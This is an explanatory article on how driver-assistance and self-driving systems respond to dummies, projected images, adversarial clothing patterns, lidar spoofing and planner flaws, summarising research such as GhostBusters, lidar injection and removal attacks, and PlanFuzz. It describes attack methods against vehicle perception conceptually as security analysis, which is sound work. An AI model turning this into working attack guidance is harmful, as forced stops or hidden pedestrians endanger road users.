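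More light didn't always help either. The Honda's average speed reduction for the white-clad dummy rose from zero with no road lighting to 95 percent at 10 lux, then fell to 62 percent at 20 lux. The Mazda did better with the reflective jacket than with black clothes in the two darker conditions, but worse in the brightest one. Because the results are so irregular, a demonstration with one outfit at one light level is very weak evidence of how the same car would respond in other conditions.

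The results with reflective strips count against the idea that a more visible dummy is more effective. David Kidd, who led the study, said that moving strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a person's motion, but that they probably confounded the cars' sensors. IIHS didn't establish why, or how many other models have the same problem.

Real crashes show a similar split between day and night, which suggests that the failures on the track also happen on the street. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian AEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The 27 percent figure also reflects crashes in which the driver was already braking or the pedestrian appeared too late, so it doesn't measure how often AEB brakes.

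### The American rule and its dummies

Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) would require new cars sold in the United States to stop for a dummy. The eCFR text requires pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) to work at any speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, a supplier of test equipment, lists the pedestrian scenarios: an adult or child who crosses from either side, a pedestrian who walks along the car's path, and one who stands still in it. The last is the official test closest to a dummy left in the road.

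Testers carry out the dark tests at 0.2 lux or less, about the light of a full moon, with each of the two headlight settings. They work on a dry, even surface with clean sensors and no rain or fog, and keep other objects at least 7.4 m from the car's path unless the scenario calls for them. A city street is far more cluttered, so a car could pass every test and still respond differently to the same mannequin outside a row of shops.

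The two false-stop tests, with a steel plate on the road and a gap between parked cars, expose the sensors to strong reflections from things that don't block the way. Neither includes a human shape. A carmaker could therefore satisfy both halves of the rule with software that brakes for anything resembling a person in the car's path. This is sensible for safety, but it would also make it easier to stop a car with a mannequin. The rule also bars carmakers from giving drivers a switch that disables AEB, with narrow exceptions for police vehicles, towing and some off-road driving, so an owner worried about forced stops would have no general way to opt out.

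None of this binds carmakers yet. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and gave most of them until September 2029 to comply. In its November 2024 amendment, Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency corrected an error in the scenario with a hidden pedestrian and rejected most of the industry's other requests. Carmakers went to court over the rule in January 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court paused the case the next month so the new administration could review the rule. The case was still pending in November 2026.

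The two-year delay announced in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* is still only a proposal, despite the title. It is open for public comment for 60 days, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final version. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, so the balance between the rule's two halves could still change.

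NHTSA justified the delay by citing "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" in time, and warned that carmakers might be unable to sell some vehicles, according to its notice as quoted by Land Line. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and said it put road users at risk. NHTSA had already postponed adding pedestrian AEB to its consumer safety ratings from model year 2026 to 2027 (Federal Register, 2025).

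The regulator doubts that new cars can consistently stop for a mannequin in the dark or at high speed, even when the mannequin meets a federal specification and stands on an empty test track.

### Volvo's inflatable pedestrian

Pedestrian AEB has failed in demonstrations with dummies since it was introduced. In September 2010, Volvo was showing journalists its new V60 near Verona, with a system that could stop for a pedestrian from up to 35 km/h. Volvo had given more than 650 demonstrations in four weeks. For the last group, three Australians, the car knocked over an inflatable dummy three times. Dowling (2010), who described the event in *Volvo in another safety demo blunder*, was driving in one of the collisions.

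The system needed detections from both its camera and its radar. The camera could detect a human shape up to 55 m ahead, and the radar measured the distance and confirmed that something was there. Radar waves pass through an air-filled dummy, so Volvo's engineers had quietly added a small reflector at its base. Wind blew the dummy over before the first failed run, and when someone stood it up again, the reflector faced the wrong way. Jonas Tisell, Volvo's head of active safety, said that the camera had detected a possible pedestrian, while the radar had picked up only a faint echo from the dummy and a stronger one from a tractor behind it.

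The tractor can't explain all three failed runs, because the videos show it in the background of only one. The weak echo is a better explanation, and it also fits the runs that succeeded. By Dowling's account, the car made ten runs at the same dummy in the same car park, at about 30 to 35 km/h, and stopped in seven. In two of the failures it braked too weakly, and in the third it didn't brake at all. A Volvo expert said later that it was unusual for the system to have worked at all with such a faint signal.

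Tisell denied that using the reflector was cheating, saying that a real person has enough mass for radar to detect. He saw no need to recalibrate the system, which he put at 90 percent accuracy. He argued that the car should brake only for real danger, and that a system tuned to 100 percent would also stop for harmless things such as windblown plastic bags.

He was describing the trade-off between misses and false stops from a carmaker's side, and his choice was reasonable for a system that backs up an attentive driver. It also gave the car some resistance to crude imitations, because a figure had to register on two sensors that work on different principles before the car would brake. But the car may also miss a real person who registers poorly on one of them. Much of the progress since 2010 has come from sensors and software that detect more real people without a matching rise in false stops.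 As those systems improve, they will probably recognise more dummies too.

### The Dawn Project and the Tesla

A better-known failure involved driver assistance. In August 2022 the Dawn Project, an American group that campaigns for software nobody can hack, released a video showing a Tesla Model 3 collide three times with a child-sized mannequin standing still directly in front of it. The group said the car was running Full Self-Driving Beta, then Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while a human supervises.

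The dispute that followed was first about whether the software was on. In the edited video, the car's screen lacked the icon and coloured path line that normally appear when the system is engaged, and the speed didn't match the group's published test procedure. The news site Electrek concluded that the software had never been engaged, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the footage a "scam video". The Dawn Project's side then provided raw footage from inside the cabin in which the screen appeared to show the system engaged. *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that the test driver also signed an affidavit saying it was engaged.

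The software was probably engaged in at least the runs shown in the raw footage. The driver's affidavit is weaker evidence, because the driver was working for the people who staged the test. The mismatched footage in the original video was a serious flaw in something presented as a safety test, even if it came from careless editing.

The test's fairness is open to question because Dan O'Dowd, who funds the Dawn Project, had commercial and political reasons to want the car to fail. He runs Green Hills Software, which sells software for automated driving. He had also run for the US Senate and, earlier that year, taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement calling for a ban on Tesla's system. He controlled how many runs took place and which ones the public saw. Three filmed collisions with no count of the other attempts can show that a failure is possible, but they can't give a failure rate.

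Tesla owners then ran their own tests with mannequins on residential streets. Some published videos of their cars avoiding the mannequin, and others found that their cars drove into it. These tests were no better controlled, since the dummies were homemade and owners had their own reasons to publish a particular result. Still, people who wanted opposite outcomes each filmed the one they wanted, roughly as one would expect if the car's response varied. Stumpf concluded that the answer to whether a Tesla would run over a child was "maybe", and that this was as bad as yes.

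If a child-sized figure standing in plain view stops the car only some of the time, that is a safety failure, but it also makes the figure an unreliable way to force a stop, at least against that software. Owners have also complained of phantom braking on clear roads, so the collisions don't mean that Tesla's software was generally slow to brake. A video of a collision also doesn't show whether the perception software missed the mannequin or the planning software disregarded it after it was detected.

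Sensors may be part of the explanation. Earlier in 2022, Luminar, which makes lidar, staged a public demonstration in which a car with its sensor detected a child-sized mannequin crossing the road, while a Tesla Model Y hit it. Tesla was by then moving to cameras alone. The result is plausible because lidar would give a car direct evidence that a figure has depth and stands in the lane. But Luminar chose the scene to sell its product, and one staged comparison can't separate the effect of the sensor from the effects of other differences between the two cars.

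### From the test track to the street

Standard targets are designed to be recognised by a car's sensors, so that tests measure whether the car brakes in time for a person rather than how it responds to a target that looks odd to radar. For any given car in good conditions, the results therefore probably overstate how reliably an improvised figure would trigger the brakes. Volvo's dummy shows how much the outcome can depend on one property that a bystander wouldn't notice.

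Carmakers also know the tests in advance. Euro NCAP publishes its scenarios, and its laboratories check manufacturers' claims about their cars' performance. Engineers can easily tune a system to the walking speeds, clothes and approach angles in the protocol, intentionally or not. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) varies the scenarios to limit this, with changes such as a different pedestrian speed, a shifted starting position, roadside clutter, obstructions and glare. These variations make narrow tuning less rewarding, although they too are public.

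The IIHS clothing tests offer some evidence that a car can rate well and still do badly when the dummy's clothes change. The dummies in the institute's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda CR-V had earned the second-best night rating, "advanced", yet it hit the dummy in most runs of the clothing study and never slowed when the dummy wore a reflective jacket. The Subaru, which had the top rating, handled nearly everything. Tuning to the standard test would produce results like the Honda's, but they don't prove that Honda did this, because a limited sensor system would produce them too and the ratings also draw on other scenarios.

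These results are hardest to apply to robotaxis, which usually carry more sensors and can begin to slow much earlier. A competent robotaxi would probably recognise a standard dummy in most conditions, since the Subaru, an ordinary 2023 car, could do so at night with the dummy in four different outfits. The results are a weaker guide to how hard a robotaxi would brake, because the tested system waits until the last moment and then brakes sharply.

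## False obstacles made of light, print and laser pulses

In a test published in 2020, Ben Nassi and other researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it at 18 mph (29 km/h) with driver assistance switched on. The dashboard displayed a pedestrian ahead, and the car braked by itself to 14 mph (23 km/h). Unlike a dummy, the projection was not a solid object that the car could hit.

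The car slowed but did not stop. A car braking gently loses 4 mph in about 0.6 seconds, so this one may have treated the picture as an obstacle only briefly. The experiment shows that a picture could make that car brake, but the team did not report a success rate over repeated runs or how hard the car braked.

The Model X also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a body where the camera detected one. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues point out in *Demo*, a short 2021 paper, that the car treated the phantom as real when its sensors disagreed in this way. They think carmakers rely on the camera in these cases because ignoring a real pedestrian whom only the camera had detected could kill someone. Volvo's 2010 system, by contrast, braked only if camera and radar agreed.

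The camera software made the mistake because of how it was trained. If the training photographs include no projections labelled as fake, nothing teaches the software to tell a person from a realistic picture of one. The same team showed that a leading pedestrian detector also marked people in printed advertisements as pedestrians.

Projection works only under limited conditions. Sunlight overpowers the image, a car's own headlights can wash out its details, and surfaces such as bricks or leaves distort it.

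The result is also old. The test car had a version of Tesla's hardware that the company has long since replaced, and Tesla has dropped radar and ultrasonic sensors from most of its new cars. A car without radar has less evidence that a picture isn't a real object, but newer software may be better at recognising pictures. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a current Tesla or a robotaxi, so it is unclear which change matters more.

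### Half a second of a stop sign

The team also tested how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected. They showed the Model X videos of a stop sign that appeared for between 41 milliseconds and one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds.

That result concerns detection only, because the car was facing a screen two metres away and was not driving towards a junction. The design also allowed few trials at each duration above 416 milliseconds, with at most 14 appearances at any one duration and only one at a full second. The perfect score is more convincing across all 105 appearances at those durations, although they all came from one car and one screen.

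A threshold of around 0.4 seconds is plausible for software that checks whether an object persists before acting on it. A carmaker could make the software ignore longer flashes by lengthening the wait, but the car would then react later to real objects too.

In a separate demonstration on a campus road, Nassi and colleagues hid a stop sign in a McDonald's video advertisement, which played on a television standing in for a digital billboard. The sign appeared in one corner of the picture for 500 milliseconds. A Model X approached with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, engaged. The car, which had newer hardware than the one in the pedestrian test, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

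The car came to a full stop for the stop sign on the billboard but not for the projected pedestrian, so the two results don't show that projected pedestrians stop Teslas. A car should stop at a stop sign, but it may only need to slow down for a pedestrian ahead. In sign-spoofing terms, the billboard was an appearing attack because it made the car detect a sign that did not exist.

The paper describes one successful demonstration and no control run with the unaltered advertisement, which would have ruled out the possibility that the car stopped for the screen itself. The team's explanation is probably right, though, because the dashboard displayed a stop sign. A supervising driver could have pressed the accelerator, but would have had to realise within a second or two that the car was stopping for no reason. A sign that lasts half a second gives the driver little chance to see what caused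 the stop.

### Telling a picture from the real thing

The same researchers proposed a defence called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera image to check each road sign that the main detector reports. Four small neural networks each process one cue, and a fifth combines their outputs to classify the sign as real or fake.

- **Context.** This network sees the area around the sign with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign would plausibly be there. A roadside post is plausible, and the middle of the road or the sky is not.
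- **Surface.** This one sees only the face of the sign. If the pattern of bricks or leaves shows through, the sign is probably a projection.
- **Light.** A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects, so this network looks for unusual brightness.
- **Depth.** As the car moves, nearby objects shift across the image faster than distant ones. The last network uses this shift to judge the shape and position of the sign. A figure projected onto a wall moves exactly as the wall does.

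The researchers split the task because a single network tends to rely on whichever cue is easiest, usually brightness, so an attacker has to defeat only that cue. In their tests, the committee identified 99.4 percent of phantom signs at a setting where it rejected no real ones, compared with 97.6 percent for a single network trained on the same task. The committee also held up much better against eight methods of designing images to deceive it. Across seven sign detectors, it cut the share of successful phantom attacks from about 90 percent to under 1 percent on average. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign, which is fast enough to run while driving.

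These are good results for projected road signs at night, the problem the team tested. All the phantoms came from drives past nine surfaces. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a clean record would be consistent with wrongly rejecting about one real sign in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes thousands of signs would sometimes ignore a real one, possibly a stop sign.

Using the same check on pedestrians is harder to justify, because a car should drive on towards an apparent pedestrian only if it is almost certain that the figure is an image. The depth cue should work better on people than on signs, since a real sign is nearly as flat as a picture of one and a real person is not. But the GhostBusters team did not test the system on people, so it has not shown that the check is reliable enough for them. A carmaker could more safely use a similar check to soften the braking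 while the car gathers more evidence.

### The actors on the bus

A story from Britain suggests that a printed picture can have the same effect without an attacker. John McDermid, a software-safety expert at the University of York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, told journalists that a driverless vehicle made an emergency stop after mistaking actors in an advertisement for people in the road. The life-size advertisement, for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, was on the side of a bus.

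The story spread in early 2026 with few of the details needed to check it. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which credits The Telegraph, gives no date, place or operator. Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*, a Romanian report based on the Express, places the incident on a London street, but neither report identifies the vehicle.

One widely shared version, Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*, blames Waymo in its headline, but the article acknowledges that McDermid did not name the company. The connection rests on timing, because he spoke at London's Science Media Centre shortly before Waymo planned to start trials in the city. He probably told the story at a Science Media Centre press briefing, introduced in *Driverless taxis coming to London*, that covered planned services from both Waymo and its British competitor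 Wayve. A general question about driverless taxis could have prompted it.

The film's 2015 release also makes it less likely that the vehicle was a Waymo. Bus advertisements for a film rarely stay up after it leaves cinemas. If the advertisement was current, the vehicle was a prototype from about that year, before Google's self-driving car project took the name Waymo in December 2016. The story is best treated as an anecdote about an unidentified and probably old vehicle.

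It is still a plausible mistake, and in one respect a picture on a bus is harder to dismiss than one projected on the road. Lidar detects a solid surface at the same distance as the printed actor, whereas it detects only flat asphalt beneath a projected pedestrian. The car's software has to recognise that surface as the flat side of a bus, which the context and depth cues are meant to help it do. If the bus was moving, the figures would also have seemed to move together across the car's view.

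McDermid worried that a sudden stop would surprise the drivers behind. That is a real danger, but his account doesn't give the speed, the traffic or the number of times the vehicle had passed similar advertisements, so we can't tell from it how common such stops are.

### Patterned clothing in a simulator

A printed image can also contain a pattern that makes software detect an object people don't see. Researchers calculate the pattern by gradually adjusting an image until a detector reports the object they want. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid such a pattern in a picture of a red camellia. They intended the detector to report a stop sign where people would see a flower on a T-shirt.

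They tested the shirts in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with the driving program Simlingo. The car approached a junction whose stop sign they had removed. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture, or two wore half each so that the halves lined up from the car's viewpoint. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. A run counted as a success only if the car stopped completely while Simlingo was reporting a stop sign. The table gives the number of successes in 10 runs.

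| Clothing | One person, standing or walking | Two people standing | Two people walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain camellia print | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Camellia with hidden pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

One person never stopped the car. Two people walking with the hidden pattern stopped it in five of ten runs, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. The same pair standing still never stopped it.

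The effect of walking is well supported. The team also tested each half of the picture separately, with and without the hidden pattern. Across all the versions with some print, the car stopped in 18 of 60 runs with walking pairs and in none of 60 with standing pairs.

The evidence that the hidden pattern itself helped is much weaker. There were five stops with the hidden pattern and three with the plain flower. If the two prints were equally effective, a difference at least that large would occur about 65 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Even the comparison with ordinary clothes, five stops against one, gives about 14 percent on the same test, which is too high to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

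Simlingo's own reports support the same conclusion. When two people walked past in the plain flower print, its output included about 26 stop signs for every pedestrian. With the hidden pattern, the ratio was about 14. On the detector that the team used to design it, the pattern had produced a false stop sign in 33 percent of test images, compared with 0.7 percent for the plain flower. That advantage seems to have largely disappeared with Simlingo. A large red shape that looks a little like a stop sign may have been enough to trigger the false reports.

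#### Why persistence mattered

A person walking alongside a car stays in view longer than someone standing on the pavement, so the software can keep reporting a false stop sign as the car nears the junction. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that each report slowed the car a little, until it was moving slowly enough for further reports to stop it. A brief error would have ended before the car had slowed much.

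The number of false reports can't explain the result by itself. Simlingo reported slightly more stop signs per run when the pair in patterned shirts stood still, 25.8 on average against 22.3 when they walked. It also reported six per run with nobody there, apparently because it was approaching a junction. The timing of the reports, and whether they continued without a break, probably mattered more. Simlingo also recognised the walkers as pedestrians much less often, 1.6 times per run instead of 8.3, which may have left the stop sign as the dominant interpretation of the scene. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

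The study is most useful for showing that a car can detect a stop sign without stopping. Even one person in a printed shirt made Simlingo detect many more stop signs than pedestrians, but the car drove on every time.

The 50 percent rate is probably a poor guide to how real cars would behave. The team chose Simlingo because it was the only one of 27 available driving programs that stopped properly at stop signs, so most of the others might have ignored a false sign just as they ignored real ones. The simulator also matched the walkers' speed to the car's more precisely than two people on a pavement could easily manage, and all the pedestrian runs took place at a single junction. The team confirmed that size was one obstacle, since the pattern stopped the car when it covered a full-size stop sign and when they enlarged a single pedestrian until the shirt was as big as the sign.

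Patterned clothing can also have the opposite effect. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe earlier work in which another team used it in CARLA to make a different driving program speed up and hit a stationary pedestrian. A person who wears such a pattern to stop cars therefore risks being hit if unfamiliar software responds by speeding up. The pattern is also unnecessary, because a person standing in front of a car already gives it a reason to brake.

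### How false lidar points arise

Lidar seems to offer a check on all these pictures, but an attacker can send laser pulses too.

If the reflection of a lidar's own pulse returns after a time t, the surface is at a distance of

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the trip there and back. A reflection from 20 m away arrives after about 133 billionths of a second. If someone else's pulse reaches the sensor at that moment and is stronger than the true reflection, the lidar records a point 20 m away, whether or not anything is there. Enough such points in neighbouring directions form a surface, and perception software may report it as a vehicle or a wall.

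In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on Lidar-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues tested this attack on Apollo, the open driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, using sensor data that Baidu had recorded on real roads. They could inject only a small cluster of points, far fewer than a real car would return at close range. By optimising the arrangement of those points, they got Apollo's detector to report a vehicle just ahead in about 75 percent of attempts.

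They then ran the altered data through Apollo's simulation software. The planning software triggered a stop, and the simulated car went from 43 km/h to zero within a second. Stopping that fast requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. The simulation shows that false points could pass through perception and cause an emergency stop decision in planning, but not how a real car would have braked. The 75 percent figure is the detection rate, not the share of attempts that made the car stop.

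### Lidar attacks on moving cars

For several years, researchers physically tested lidar spoofing only in laboratories or car parks, on targets that stood still or moved at no more than 5 km/h. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, reported attacks on a car travelling at 60 km/h and, in separate tests, on a vehicle controlled by driving software. They believe they were the first to do either.

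The team injected a false wall in front of a car that was travelling at 60 km/h with an older type of lidar on its roof. A person was driving, and no software controlled the brakes. The team measured how many false points reached the sensor data. The count averaged about 250 when the car was 50 to 60 m from the wall and peaked at just over 1,000 between 20 and 30 m.

The team argues that a car would have to brake hard, because it needs about 20 m to stop from 60 km/h. Whether it would depends on when its software recognised the wall. With a reaction delay of half a second, a car that detected the wall at 55 m could stop by braking at about 3 m/s², which passengers would feel but which is well short of emergency braking. A car that detected it only at 25 m would need more than 8 m/s², close to the limit of its tyres. The test didn't measure detection distance, so the high-speed result supports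 the claim that injection is possible but doesn't show how hard a car would brake.

The team also ran a closed-loop test, in which the software's decisions controlled the vehicle. They used a small development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, again with an older lidar. With no attack, the vehicle drove along a private road at 15 km/h. When the team injected a false wall, it stopped in front of the wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

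This was a real forced stop with nothing solid in the road, and it remains some of the strongest evidence that false sensor data can halt a vehicle. The speed was low because of the test road. A car can stop gently from 15 km/h in about 5 m, so the test doesn't demonstrate hard braking. The team also reports no success rate. Autoware identified obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, so almost any dense cluster counted as an object. A commercial robotaxi compares several sensors and may use stricter rules.

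#### Why newer lidars resist injection

The false wall depended on precise timing. An attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing and when it will fire next, so that each false pulse arrives with the right delay. Older lidars follow a fixed schedule, which makes this possible.

Many newer lidars vary the firing time at random. The lidar records when it fired, so it can still time its own reflections correctly, but the attacker has to guess. An error of 100 billionths of a second moves a false point by 15 m. When the errors differ from pulse to pulse, points meant to form a wall scatter over a wide range of distances, and the software finds no coherent surface. Sato and colleagues conclude that timing randomisation makes this kind of synchronised attack virtually impossible.

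Manufacturers introduced the feature mainly to keep lidars on different cars from interfering with each other. Protection against attackers was a side effect, so its strength varies, and the team urges manufacturers to randomise as much as they can. The feature also doesn't protect cars that still carry older sensors.

#### Hiding a real obstacle

Randomised timing is much less useful against removal attacks, which make a lidar miss a real object. These attacks overwhelm the true reflections with so many false pulses that the object's outline disappears, which doesn't require placing a point at a chosen distance.

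Removal attacks hide real obstacles from a car's lidar, so they can keep a car from stopping but don't help someone who wants to force a stop. In the high-speed tests, Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a newer lidar in at least 96 percent of measurements until the car was 20 m away. A person was driving, and the pedestrian stood beside the lane for safety. In the closed-loop test, the Autoware vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the inflatable car at about 5 km/h.

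Some lidars use a defence called pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepting only reflections with the matching gap. The team developed an attack that gets past this, but the evidence that it works at high speed is weaker than the headline figures imply. The attack hid the pedestrian in every measurement beyond 40 m. Between 20 and 30 m, its success rate at 60 km/h was 50 percent, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time in that range even without an attack. If the team counted every missed detection as a success, the attack made no measurable difference at the distance where braking becomes urgent.

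Sato and colleagues recommend that cars check for the distinctive noise that removal attacks leave in the data, and suggest slowing down when it appears. Slowing down is sensible, since a car that can't trust its main sensor shouldn't continue at full speed. But it would also give an attacker another way to slow a car with a newer lidar, because the noise alone would trigger the precaution.

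## Harmless objects beside the lane that halt the planning software

An error in planning alone can make driving software stop for a harmless box beside the road. Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz to search for such errors by fuzzing, in which one program generates large numbers of inputs for another and records the ones that make it fail.

Most fuzzing tools look for software crashes and freezes, which a computer can easily recognise. An over-cautious planner keeps running and returns a valid decision to stop, so the tool has to work out whether the stop was necessary.

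### When a stop counts as a mistake

Wan and colleagues made this judgement possible by leaving out objects directly ahead of the car. The right response to a box in the lane depends on its size, the room to pass and any oncoming traffic. If every object is outside the lane and none is moving towards it, the car should carry on.

The team calls such a rule a planning invariant because it should hold however the surrounding objects are arranged. Each invariant consists of a driving situation, limits on the objects around the car, and the behaviour the car should keep to. A car following a lane, for example, should keep driving as long as all the objects stay within their limits.

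A stationary object is within its limits if its whole outline lies outside the lane. For a lane of width w, every point on the outline has to satisfy

|l| > w/2

where l is the point's sideways distance from the centre of the lane. Other vehicles must follow the car or keep to their own lanes. Pedestrians must stay off the road and not head towards it. The team based these limits on ordinary driving norms, such as those in California's driver handbook, and wrote invariants for eight situations: single-lane roads, multi-lane roads, lane changes, passing a blocked lane, three kinds of junction, and parking.

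The invariants are reasonable, though a little stricter than everyday judgement. A box a centimetre outside the lane counts as harmless under the rule, but many careful drivers would at least slow down for it. Many would also pause for someone standing beside a crosswalk. Most of the stops PlanFuzz found are still clearly wrong, because the car stops permanently instead of hesitating briefly.

### How the search closes in on a flaw

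PlanFuzz starts from a recorded moment in a simulated drive and adds objects to the scene. It gives the planner their exact type, size and position, so a perception error can't cause a stop. If a randomly placed object breaks the invariant's limits, the tool moves it back within them. It then runs the planner, keeps the scenes that came closest to a needless stop, varies them, and repeats the process. A run ends when the tool finds a flaw or makes no progress for 100 rounds.

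The planner's output is usually just go or stop, so it doesn't show how close a scene came to causing a stop. PlanFuzz therefore measures how far the comparisons inside the planner's code are from changing the decision. Suppose the planner stops if the free width of the lane is less than the car's width of 2.11 m. If one scene leaves 2.5 m and another leaves 2.3 m, the planner drives on in both, but the second is 0.2 m closer to a stop. PlanFuzz keeps the second scene and varies it further.

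A decision to stop usually depends on several such checks, and the tool combines them into a single score. In simplified form,

D = Σ sᵢgᵢ

where sᵢ is the number of branching steps in the code between check i and the decision to stop. The value gᵢ is 1 if the planner never reached that check, and falls towards 0 as the check approaches the point where its result would change. The full version gives less weight to checks that affect the stop only indirectly. The search tries to make D as small as possible.

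When the team reran the search from scenes known to lead to flaws, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each one. A general-purpose fuzzer found none in 24 hours. But when the team replaced the score with random placement and kept the limits on objects, the search still found all nine flaws, in 208 seconds on average. This suggests the flaws were not especially hard to find from those starting scenes. Objects on an ordinary street could plausibly trigger some of them without an attacker.

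### Nine flaws in two driving systems

The team tested the planners from versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo, which differ considerably, and one from Autoware. All three follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. The tests started from 28,789 recorded planning decisions.

| Software | Driving task | Planner's mistaken conclusion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane leave too little room | Permanent stop |
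| Apollo | Changing lane | A car following behind occupies the next lane | No lane change |
| Apollo | Passing a blocked lane | A parked vehicle is part of a queue that will move | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blocked lane | Separate roadside objects form one large obstruction to the view | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Junction with signals | A pedestrian standing off the road is in the way | Permanent stop |
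| Apollo | Junction with signals | A pedestrian leaving the junction is approaching | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Junction with a stop sign | Parked bicycles are waiting for their turn | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane leave too little room | Permanent stop, possibly an emergency stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles in neighbouring lanes block the way | Emergency stop |

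All seven Apollo flaws were in both versions, and the team confirmed they were also in version 6.0, the latest at the time. The team tested Autoware only on following a lane, so its shorter list of flaws isn't evidence that it's the better planner.

By the paper's count, eight of the nine flaws can keep a car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth causes an emergency stop. The count puts each flaw in only one group, but at least three can cause an emergency stop, because the pedestrian leaving the junction can also make Apollo brake hard and, according to the paper, objects beside the lane can do the same to Autoware. PlanFuzz is still better evidence that harmless objects can strand a car than that they can make it brake suddenly.

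The mistakes at junctions come from crude tests of what other people intend to do. Apollo treats a pedestrian as approaching if she is moving closer to the car. This includes someone who has finished crossing and is walking along the pavement towards the car, even though she will never enter its path. At a stop sign, Apollo lists the road users who arrived first and waits for them to leave. Its distance limit is so generous that the list can include bicycles parked off the road, in which case the car keeps waiting because they never leave.

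The team attributes eight of the nine flaws to overly cautious settings or logic. The ninth is probably a programming mistake. When Apollo checks whether an object blocks its view of the road ahead, it doesn't reset its measurements between objects. It can then combine the edge of one box with the edge of another and wrongly detect a single wide object blocking the view.

### A safety margin wider than the lane allows

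The clearest example is Apollo's check for whether a lane has enough room. The software starts with the full width of the lane, then adds a safety margin beside each stationary object. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, it treats the lane as blocked. With an object flush against each edge of the lane, the lane is blocked when

w − 2b < c

where w is the lane's width, b is the margin and c is the width of the car. The simplified code in the paper sets c at 2.11 m, including the mirrors, and b at 0.4 m. Any lane narrower than 2.11 + 0.8 = 2.91 m therefore counts as blocked, although nothing stands in it.

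Wan and colleagues give the example of a lane 2.7 m wide, the minimum for American urban roads. The two margins reduce the usable width to 1.9 m, which is too narrow for the car. The car would actually fit with almost 30 cm to spare on each side. On a road with only one lane, Apollo therefore stops permanently.

This flaw affects only narrow lanes. A 3 m lane with objects on both sides leaves 2.2 m after the margins, which is enough for the car to drive on. A 2.7 m lane with objects on only one side leaves 2.3 m, which is also enough.

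Autoware had the same flaw in a much worse form because its margin was 1.2 m. In a 3.5 m lane, objects at both edges would leave only 1.1 m. The paper puts the widest lane that Autoware could treat as blocked at 4.35 m, which includes almost every ordinary lane. (The formula gives 4.51 m for a car as wide as Apollo's, so the team presumably assumed a narrower one.)

Both margins have some justification. A car needs to allow for errors in its own position and in the measured outline of a box, and a gap that is safe at walking pace may be dangerous at 50 km/h. The mistake was to apply a fixed margin at every speed and then to treat a tight gap as impassable, when most drivers would slow down and go through.

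### From the simulator to a robotaxi

The team took one flaw from each of three groups (following a lane, crossing a junction and changing lane) and tested each more than ten times in a simulator with the complete driving software. In the Autoware example, the car began to slow as soon as it detected two boxes beside the road, and it stopped about 10 m short of them. It was still there half an hour later, and the team concluded from reading the code that it would never have moved.

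Wan and colleagues also prepared a demonstration for a 2022 workshop. In it, the same Autoware flaw made a car stop sharply on a simulated motorway exit, and another vehicle then hit it from behind. The demonstration illustrates the danger but can't show how likely such a collision is, because the outcome depends on how the simulated vehicle behind drives.

For a physical test, the team marked out a 3.5 m lane in a car park and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the car through while its lidar recorded the scene. When the team later ran Autoware on the recordings, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the flaw, although Autoware wasn't controlling the car in this test. If it had been, the car would probably have stopped, because slowing down wouldn't have made the lane wider.

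None of these tests involved a commercial robotaxi. PlanFuzz needs the source code, which companies such as Waymo don't publish, and the team acknowledges it could test only open-source systems. Route Fifty's *Roadside Objects Can Trick Driverless Cars* went beyond the study by applying the result to driverless cars in general.

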